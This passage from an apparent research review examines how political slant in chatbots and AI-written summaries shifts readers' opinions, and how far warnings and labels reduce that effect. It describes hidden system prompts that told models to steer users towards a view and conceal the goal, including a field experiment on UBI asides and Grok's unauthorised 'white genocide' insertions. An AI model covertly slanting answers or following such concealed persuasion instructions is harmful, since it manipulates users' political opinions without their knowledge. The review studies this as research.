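Opinions about guns are more settled than opinions about a strike in 1919. The steered chats show that a model can still change opinions about guns by arguing, but they don't show that emphasis alone can.

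The use of **different models** explains little by itself. GPT-4o wrote the history summaries and was one of the liberal-leaning models in the gun-control chats. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how six models changed opinions.

A person can become less sure about gun control and still give the same yes-or-no answer, so a scale detects changes that a yes-or-no question misses. When opinions cluster around the dividing line between yes and no, the loss from using a yes-or-no question is modest, and a study can make up for it with about 1.6 times as many participants. The loss is greater on an issue where most people are firmly on one side, because few are close enough to the line to cross it.

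In the experiment with the deliberative-poll proposals, conversations with models that had no side to argue changed views significantly more than chats about travel did. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and many of the proposals were less familiar than gun control. People may have become more favourable to one liberal proposal and less favourable to another, and such changes cancel out when researchers count only movement to the left or right. A default conversation can therefore change opinions by informing people rather than through its political slant.

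On present evidence, the default slant of a full summary of an unfamiliar subject probably has a small effect on readers' opinions, perhaps a d of 0.1, and the effect of a short chat about a well-known policy is close to zero. The estimate for summaries rests on one model's accounts of two events.

### An experiment that would decide

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would use one model and two subjects, the Seattle strike and gun control. For each subject, researchers would randomly assign people to read the model's default summary, chat with the model, read a Wikipedia article of the same length, or do nothing. Everyone would answer both on a scale and with a yes or no, and human raters from both parties would score the slant of every summary and chat.

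If the summary readers differed from the Wikipedia readers but not from the people who did nothing, the baseline would explain the history result. If the summary changed opinions on both subjects and the chat on neither, the format would matter. Chats might contain less slant, or the same slant might persuade people less in a chat, and the raters' scores would help to show which. If opinions changed about strikes but not about guns, and the raters found the two summaries equally slanted, that would suggest that familiarity matters. Repeating the study with another model would test whether GPT-4o was unusual.

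An 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 on the scale would require about 1,600 people in each of the eight groups, or nearly 13,000 in all. That is about three times as many as took part in the deliberative-poll comparison.

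## Which readers move, and whether noticing the slant protects them

The same average effect can come from readers who respond in different ways. Suppose a liberal summary of the Seattle strike moves its readers 0.2 points to the left on average, and liberals, moderates and conservatives each make up a third of those readers. Any of the patterns below would produce that average. Positive numbers mean movement to the left.

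| Pattern | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel movement: everyone moves the same way | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement: people move when the text suits them | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Backlash: some people move away from the text | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

With parallel movement, liberals and conservatives both shift but stay as far apart as before. With reinforcement, each side moves further towards its own pole if it reads texts that share its slant. With backlash, a single liberal text is enough to drive the two sides apart. Psychologists have reason to expect the last two patterns because people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and find fault with information that doesn't.

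### Readers' politics in the history experiment

Shu and colleagues asked participants about their ideology and estimated each summary's effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The table shows the shifts, in points on the five-point scale, relative to Wikipedia readers of the same ideology.

| Version read | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal framing | +0.205 | +0.177 | +0.190 |
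| Conservative framing | not significant | not significant | −0.173 |

The liberal summaries produced parallel movement. If each ideological group had about 160 readers per version, with the usual standard deviation of 0.75 points, the 95% confidence interval for conservatives' average shift runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.35 points. This interval excludes backlash among conservatives as a group, though individual readers may still have moved the other way.

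Only conservatives moved significantly after reading the conservative summaries, which is consistent with reinforcement but does not show that they responded more than other readers. Suppose moderates had moved 0.10 points to the right. With 160 readers per version, the interval around that shift would include zero, so it would not be significant, while the conservatives' shift of 0.173 would be. The difference between the two shifts would be only 0.07 points, with an interval from about −0.16 to 0.31. Showing that conservatives respond more than moderates requires testing that difference directly.

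Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". An ordinary non-significant result can mean either that nothing happened or that there were too few readers to tell, and a Bayesian test helps distinguish the two. The tests gave moderate evidence that the conservative summaries did not affect moderates and strong evidence that they did not affect liberals. By a common convention, "strong" means that the data are at least ten times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. The results depend partly on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and a very small shift can look like no effect.

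The averages suggest that moderates may have shifted too. If conservatives, moderates and liberals each made up a third of the sample, the conservatives' shift of 0.173 points would contribute only about 0.06 to the overall shift of 0.11. If liberals did not move, moderates would need to have moved about 0.16 points, nearly as far as conservatives, to make up the difference. Chance differences in the political makeup of the groups being compared could also explain some of the overall shift. The evidence that liberals resisted the conservative summaries is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about moderates is weak.

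These estimates imply that the effect on polarization depends on who reads which version. If liberals read the liberal summaries and conservatives read the conservative ones, the gap between their opinions would be about 0.38 points wider than if both groups read Wikipedia. If everyone read the liberal summaries, the gap would hardly change. If each group read the other's version and liberals' opinions did not change, the gap would shrink by about 0.19 points. The first case is realistic for chatbots, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models shift their answers towards the user's ideology when they have information about it.

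### Why the conservative summaries moved fewer people

Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own lean. If the conflict had only made the text weaker, conservatives should have moved less too, but they moved 0.173 points, almost as far as liberals moved after reading the liberal version. The explanation fits better if the conflict produced a text whose emphasis appeals to convinced conservatives and few other people. Raters from both parties could test this by scoring the summaries for slant and quality without knowing which prompt produced them.

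A lack of room on the scale cannot explain the result. Liberals started nearest the liberal end, so they had the most room to move right and the least to move left, yet they moved left.

The choice of events may have mattered, since both were protests by left-wing movements and liberals may hold firmer opinions on the related issues than conservatives do. In that case, an account of a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march might move liberals more than conservatives. It is less likely that liberals are harder to move in general, because Democrats moved towards the conservative model on both kinds of topic in the chats that Fisher and colleagues ran.

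### Arguments against a person's own party

Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their party's side than when it argued for it, though they had predicted about equal movement. The odds ratio for the difference was 0.51 (0.31 to 0.83), or about six percentage points. At that ratio, a model that doubled the odds of a given answer among people whose party favours it would leave the odds about unchanged among people from the other party.

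The finding contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study. It was significant when they pooled steered and natural conversations, but not in either kind alone after correction for multiple tests. The separate estimates, 0.48 for steered conversations and 0.55 for natural ones, are close to the pooled 0.51, so the loss of significance reflects smaller samples and stricter thresholds. It does not suggest that the effect occurs in only one kind of conversation.

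Taken at face value, the 0.55 would mean that the two groups moved in opposite directions, since natural conversations had no detectable average effect. For instance, the odds ratio might be 1.3 among people whose party the model favoured and 0.7 among people whose party it opposed, which would be a small backlash in the second group that is not visible in the average. The estimate is too uncertain to establish this, and the researchers want the party result replicated before anyone relies on it.

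The researchers also tested five other traits: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the variety of news a person follows. None made a significant difference after correction. People who thought language models were neutral moved somewhat less than others in natural conversations and somewhat more in steered ones, which the researchers treat as noise. On this evidence, asking users how much they know about politics or chatbots would not identify the susceptible ones.

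Conservatives in the history experiment moved towards a liberal text as readily as anyone else, whereas people in the chats resisted arguments against their party. The topics may explain the difference. Most Americans know which party favours gun control, so they can recognize an argument from the other side. A summary of a 1919 strike gives them fewer signs that it is slanted.

If recognizing an opponent caused backlash, we would expect to see it when a chatbot openly declares its party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports an experiment on this with 1,983 American adults. Each participant chose an issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers found no sign that people's positions softened or hardened,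 even when the chatbot claimed the other party and disagreed with them. Persuasion would have been difficult on issues people cared about, but those are also where we would most expect backlash.

### People who notice the slant by themselves

Noticing a chatbot's bias does not necessarily stop it from changing someone's mind. After the conversations, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their model had been biased. About 54% of those who had talked to a partisan model said it probably or definitely was. Their opinions and budgets did not move significantly less than those of people who had not noticed the bias.

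This is weak evidence that awareness is useless. Only about 100 people noticed the bias, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Noticing also wasn't random. Participants who drew out the model's most one-sided answers would have been the most likely to spot the slant and also the most exposed to it, and the extra exposure could cancel out any protection from noticing. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The 54% also doesn't measure how well people can detect bias, because that would require knowing how often people call a neutral model biased.

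They found slightly more encouraging results for knowledge of AI. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by biased models on the conservative topics. The other signs of protection were marginal, though, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. Aldahoul and colleagues, with about five times as many participants, did not find that familiarity with language models protected readers.

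People may be worse at noticing slant when a tool helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

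Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in 2026, with more than 2,500 participants in two experiments. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one participant typed "In my view," the AI assistant suggested finishing the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who received slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote without the assistant.

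That is more than twice the effect of the liberal summaries in the history experiment, but the comparison is loose because here the assistant argued for a side and the survey asked about that same issue. People can persuade themselves by writing an argument down, but this cannot fully explain the shift, since the opinions of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

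Warnings did not help these writers. The researchers tried a disclaimer like the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that alerting people to the bias failed both before and after they wrote.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

Other warnings have reduced persuasion considerably, and the difference seems to depend on their content. A warning can be a label identifying a text as AI-generated, or a disclaimer that AI makes mistakes or has biases. A stronger warning can tell readers that the AI is trying to persuade them or that it favours the opposing party.

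*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved people by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (−1.73 to 1.96), so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the small difference.

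Party made no significant difference. However, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only 20% of the participants supported the Republicans, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference. Older people did respond less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. This appeared to show that labels work, but people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it. Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by measuring support for the policy before and after reading.

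Labels don't reduce persuasion in conversation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. People moved 12.6 points towards its position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Few participants could have learned anything new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew that they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the group that saw no label remembered seeing one.

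The experiment took place just before Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The article requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Knowing this may be valuable for other reasons, but it would not protect someone from a slanted account of the Seattle strike.

### Warnings about error and warnings about motive

A warning about AI error can work if people can check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. A general warning about possible errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias and repeat it when they later worked alone. But warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than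 people who worked without it.

In that task, a sceptical participant could look at the cells again, but someone reading a political summary cannot check it that way. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes only prompts them to look for false statements, and a summary can be slanted without containing any.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) compared an even-handed warning about bias with partisan ones. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a message about the model. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

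The even-handed message said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should not treat them as the final word on contested issues. It had almost no effect on persuasion. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that the message reduced the shift in opinion by 0.026 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with a shift of 1.20 points in the group that saw no message. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true reduction could still be about a sixth of that shift.

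The partisan messages warned readers that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party. They reduced the shift from 1.20 points to 0.93, or by 23%. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. It reduced the shift to 0.86 points, or by 28% (16% to 40%). Among people who strongly believed the misconception at the start, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

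The heavier message was itself an example of framing, because the researchers chose different true facts about Altman to make the same chatbot seem hostile to each side. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to Joe Biden's campaign. Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticized the Democratic Party.

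Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much the heavier message protected them (p = .40), though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The messages made members of both parties more suspicious and mostly removed that difference.

A warning can work without mentioning party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the warning cut the shift in opinion by 48% (37% to 60%). The models were GPT-4.1, arguing about housing policy, and Grok 4.5, arguing about one of fifteen political topics. In the second experiment, also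 telling some people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because it depends heavily on how the results are pooled. Orchinik and Rand converted each comparison into a percentage before averaging. Measured in points, the average reduction was 2.06, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift in the control groups. A quarter isn't a better estimate than 48%, because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

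Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction of similar size. A third group of participants saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's real prompt, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to conceal its goal. They moved 6.3 points, about half as far as the other groups. The card's effect did not vary significantly with their starting opinion of the policy.

| What people learned before or during the task | Reduction in opinion change |
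|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | none detected |
| They were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | none detected |
| AI systems can be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, even-handed message) | none detected |
| The writing assistant could be wrong or biased (Science News, Digital Watch) | none detected |
| The model favours the opposing party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% to 28% |
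| Models can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% |
| This chatbot's instructions are to persuade them and hide it (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | about 50% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different topics and models. They are also based on before-and-after changes, some of which might have happened without any conversation. For example, if 0.2 of the 1.20-point change in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had other causes, the heavier warning removed 34% of the persuasion caused by the conversation, rather than 28%.

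Still, the pattern makes sense. People already know that they are using an AI and that it can be wrong, but they may not have considered that somebody could have instructed it to change their minds. In most of these chats, only the warning would have suggested this.

### How warned people resist

A warned person could stop reading, dismiss whatever the chatbot writes, or argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had seen the heavier message wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they had become more dismissive. In the British experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing and sent slightly more messages than the control group.

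This may help explain why warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, since a suggestion that finishes the user's own sentence does not present an opponent to argue with. A written summary doesn't either. Someone who has read only the conservative account of the Seattle strike can suspect that it leaves something out, but cannot guess that it omits the strikers' food halls. They would have to look for another account, and none of these experiments measured whether a warning makes people do that. All the successful warnings involved chatbots with advocacy prompts, so how a warning would affect readers of a summary written under a framing prompt is unknown.

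### Less persuasion is not always protection

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was meant to correct misconceptions. The partisan messages made it less persuasive, so more people kept beliefs that most economists consider wrong. A politician could use the same technique to keep supporters from accepting an accurate correction. The heavier message also reduced people's general trust in chatbots slightly (d = −0.10) and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

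A useful warning would make people resist slanted answers more than balanced ones. Orchinik and Rand's warning is more promising in this respect because it did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated change was −0.83 points on a 100-point scale (−2.35 to 0.69). But trust in AI is an indirect measure of discernment. Every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not test whether warned people would still learn from an honest one. Testing that would require giving the same warning to readers of slanted summaries and readers of balanced ones.

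Who issues the warning also matters. An operator who adds covert slant has no reason to disclose it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a company could publish a misleading statement of purpose. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, and they expect the effect to weaken as people get used to seeing the notices. A general warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested does not need the operator's cooperation. A school or library could give it to people before they open the chatbot, without knowing which side the answers favour.

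## How often slanted answers reach people in ordinary use

Political slant in a chatbot affects only the people who encounter it, and warnings help only those people. In most of the experiments so far, researchers ensured that participants encountered slant by recruiting them to read about the Seattle strike or discuss gun control. Most people who use a chatbot in a given week won't ask about either topic.

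Exposure means whether and how often a person sees slanted content on a given issue. The average change across all users depends on exposure and on the effect on those exposed. If a liberal summary of a strike moves its readers by 0.2 points, and one user in fifty asks about the strike, the average shift across all users is 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 points. A survey experiment can measure the 0.2-point effect but not the share of users who would ask, because the researchers set exposure close to 100%.

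### Grok's answers about South Africa

An operator can expose more people to slanted answers by making a chatbot raise a subject that nobody asked about. On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when asked to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok went on to explain the genocide claim and a controversial anti-apartheid song. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic".

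heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the statements as false and says users noticed them because they were unrelated to the questions asked. The wording was less likely to alert users. The reply about Scherzer called the genocide claim "highly debated", and someone who had asked about violence against South African farmers might have taken that phrase for balance.

Grok stopped bringing up "white genocide" within a few hours, and many of its replies about it were deleted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI planned safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review. Whether the episode changed any reader's opinion is unknown.

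A chatbot that raises a subject in every conversation reaches everybody, but people soon notice. Raising the subject only at suitable moments attracts less attention but reaches fewer people.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in a preregistered field experiment. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled on a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform offered web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to do tasks such as planning trips so that they would get used to the platform.

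A computer randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. The control group of 1,106 people kept an ordinary chatbot. Another 1,422 people got one with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. The remaining 632 kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey, in which the other two groups chatted about autumn instead. During the eight weeks, participants chose their own topics and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

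The hidden instruction told the model to advocate with restraint. If someone opposed UBI, the model was to act as a proponent and "gently guide" the conversation towards support. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was to mention UBI and add a sentence or two in its favour, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was to leave UBI out. For people who supported UBI, the model got the same instruction with the positions reversed.

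The researchers chose UBI because politicians seldom discuss it, so people's opinions should be easier to change. It also comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, and AI companies plausibly have an interest in promoting it as a response to unemployment caused by their products.

The table shows how far each treatment moved opinion towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% intervals where available.

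| Measure | Eight weeks of covert asides | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant (p = .025) based on a planned one-sided test, which looks for movement only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would put it right at the 5% threshold, and the interval around the estimate extends just below zero. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it shows that the average effect is unlikely to be more than about a fifth of the open conversation's.

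The percentage-point figures come from an analysis the researchers added after seeing the data. They counted support for the $1,500 payment as a vote in favour and neutral answers as votes against. Most participants supported UBI at the start and heard arguments against it, so a supporter who moved to "neutral" counted as a changed vote. This may partly explain why the change was 21 points, rather than the 14 that a shift of 0.36 would normally produce when opinion is about evenly split.

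The researchers' method of measurement also favored the open conversation. Participants answered the UBI questions, heard a chatbot argue about UBI, and immediately answered the same questions again, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The covert group was less likely to guess because its survey came at the end of eight weeks of trip planning and homework.

### Why the covert asides did so little

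The chatbot raised universal basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly twice per person on average. Over the whole period, 60% of the group saw at least one mention.

After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. They estimate that reaching as many people at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks.

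Some of the mentions were also weak arguments. Although the instructions for and against UBI mirrored each other, the chatbot often acknowledged UBI's benefits before expressing doubts, while its asides in favour tended to leave out the drawbacks. Asides in favour were also easier to fit into a conversation, so opponents of UBI, who received these, had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning it, compared with 1.8 for supporters.

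Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who encountered an argument from the chatbot. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136).

Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. If each covert argument had been as effective as the open conversation, reaching half the group would have produced an average shift of about 0.18. The actual shift was less than a fifth of that because the covert exposure was also weaker.

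The effect was weak partly because the covert chatbot said less about UBI. In conversations where it raised UBI, the sentences naming it contained a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The same models had larger effects in a separate test with 1,000 people, where a single conversation in which they argued about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude.

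Timing probably matters too, because the open conversation ended just before the final questions, while an aside might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert instruction had an average effect of 0.099, or about 0.14 on those it reached. That is around two fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers chose this comparison afterwards, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else, so they caution against treating the estimate as causal. But it suggests that an aside can have a noticeable effect that mostly fades.

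More exposure did not detectably increase the effect. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each participant would provide. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions did not shift detectably more. This is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the overall effect was just 0.034, and even an increase strictly proportional to exposure would have been too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

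### What the users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased (by 0.120 standard deviations) and to feel that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.128). They were also less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it (both by 0.113). The covert prompt changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than three times as much as it changed their opinion of UBI.

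The experiment by Velez and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it could drive users away. The differences in ratings were barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .049). The covert group trusted the platform as much as the others did, by their own report, and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments gave dissatisfied people a reason to stay.

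Most people probably noticed little bias. Their ratings of how biased the chatbot was rose by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight moving up one step. The open conversation raised the same rating by 1.28 standard deviations. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

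### Slanted answers to questions people ask

The experiment tested one way of using a system prompt, in which a chatbot slips an argument about a single policy into conversations about something else. A general liberal or conservative framing prompt would instead affect the answer whenever a user asked about immigration, taxes or the Seattle strike. Every sentence of that answer could contribute to the slant while staying on the subject, and the user would already be interested enough to have asked.

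A smaller test on the same platform comes closer to this. In July, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues randomly gave participants' chatbots one of two instructions about social media and mental health. One was to make the case for the benefits, not volunteer any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other was to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The first instruction counts as advocacy, but much of it concerned which information to select and emphasise.

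People who used the favourable chatbot were 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240) more positive about social media afterwards than people who used the balanced one. That is about two and a half times the estimate for people who encountered a covert argument about UBI, and similar to the effects of the slanted history summaries. The shift came mainly from participants becoming less convinced that heavy use damages young people's mental health and that scientists agree social media is harmful. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media did not change detectably. The test was not preregistered, and participants were paid to discuss the subject.

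A slanted answer therefore probably influences the person who asked for it more than an aside does. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on most political issues than they found for UBI. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported ideas similar to UBI, so fewer people have a party line to defend on it. The researchers also expect political questions to come mainly from users who are strongly interested in politics, whose opinions are usually hard to change. The payments and added features created more opportunities for slant than ordinary use would.

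The researchers acknowledge several reasons why a determined company might have a larger effect than their study found. It could use a less restrained instruction, or train the model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt. It could also draw on biased sources, which outsiders could use to influence answers too. Its users might have used the chatbot for years, compared with about four weeks in the study, and would have no reason to think they were in an experiment.

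A general slant would also leave more evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, which outside auditors can check, and that a general slant would change answers on many topics. An auditor could compare a chatbot's answers to the same questions from before and after a suspected change. Without the earlier answers, it would be much harder to tell whether an accurate but selective summary was slanted, for the same reasons that default slant is hard to measure.

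### How often people bring up politics

How often people are exposed to a framing prompt depends on what they ask. The field experiment recorded 202,521 conversations over eight weeks, or about 64 per person. The table shows the percentage of conversations on each of several subjects and how many that is for the average participant.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Conversations per person in eight weeks |
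|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.03 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| War in Iran | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 2026 midterm elections | 0.74% | 0.5 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 2.9 |

At these rates, a slanted account of immigration would reach at most about one user in five over eight weeks. If it shifted each reader's opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, as the social-media instruction did, the average shift across all users would be about 0.03. That is roughly the same as for the covert UBI asides, which would affect each reader less but reach more people. This is only an illustration, since people's views on immigration are probably harder to change than their views on social media.

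Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, which would be roughly 25 conversations in the sample. At the 5.75% rate, a person who had 64 conversations in eight weeks would have nearly four on political or social topics. Regular users would therefore often encounter a general slant, but seldom more than once on the same issue.

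The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, similar to home furnishing. It counts conversations by their main topic, whereas the 5.75% figure includes any that touch on public policy or social issues. In the earlier data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation, the kind of answer that a framing prompt would slant.

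Elections increase these shares. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share.

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing the options or deciding. Voters who spoke to NPR also relied on chatbots for races that get little news coverage. Many voters know as little about these contests beforehand as most readers did about the Seattle strike. Average exposure to slanted answers could therefore be low but concentrated in the contests where opinions are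 easiest to change.

All the Claude figures describe the users of one company's product. Surveys cover the whole population but depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 US adults. About half used chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the 2026 elections.

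*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The 3% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.01%, because the survey counts people who have ever asked, while Anthropic counts individual conversations. The survey's wording is also broader, since a person can ask how to compare two candidates without asking which one to pick.

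Other surveys give higher figures for broader questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of adults used chatbots to get news. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. About 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms.

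Averages also don't show that a few people have very high exposure. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his political beliefs and compared the Senate candidates on issues that mattered to him. A count of conversations could record those hours as one conversation, the same as a question about polling hours. Johnson considered ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". The researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a user's existing political leaning.

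People also see AI summaries in search results, without opening a chatbot. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. In August 2026, 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. The survey does not show how many of these summaries were about politics. Still, slanted text like the one-sided summaries in the raw-milk experiment could probably reach more people through search than through chatbots.

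### How long a shift lasts

Repeated slanted answers will have little cumulative effect if each shift in opinion fades before the next exposure. The social-media test provides the most detailed record of fading, because Velez and colleagues kept asking the same questions after they removed the instructions on 29 July.

| Time since the first survey | Remaining shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
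| First survey, with the instructions still active | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 (not significant) |

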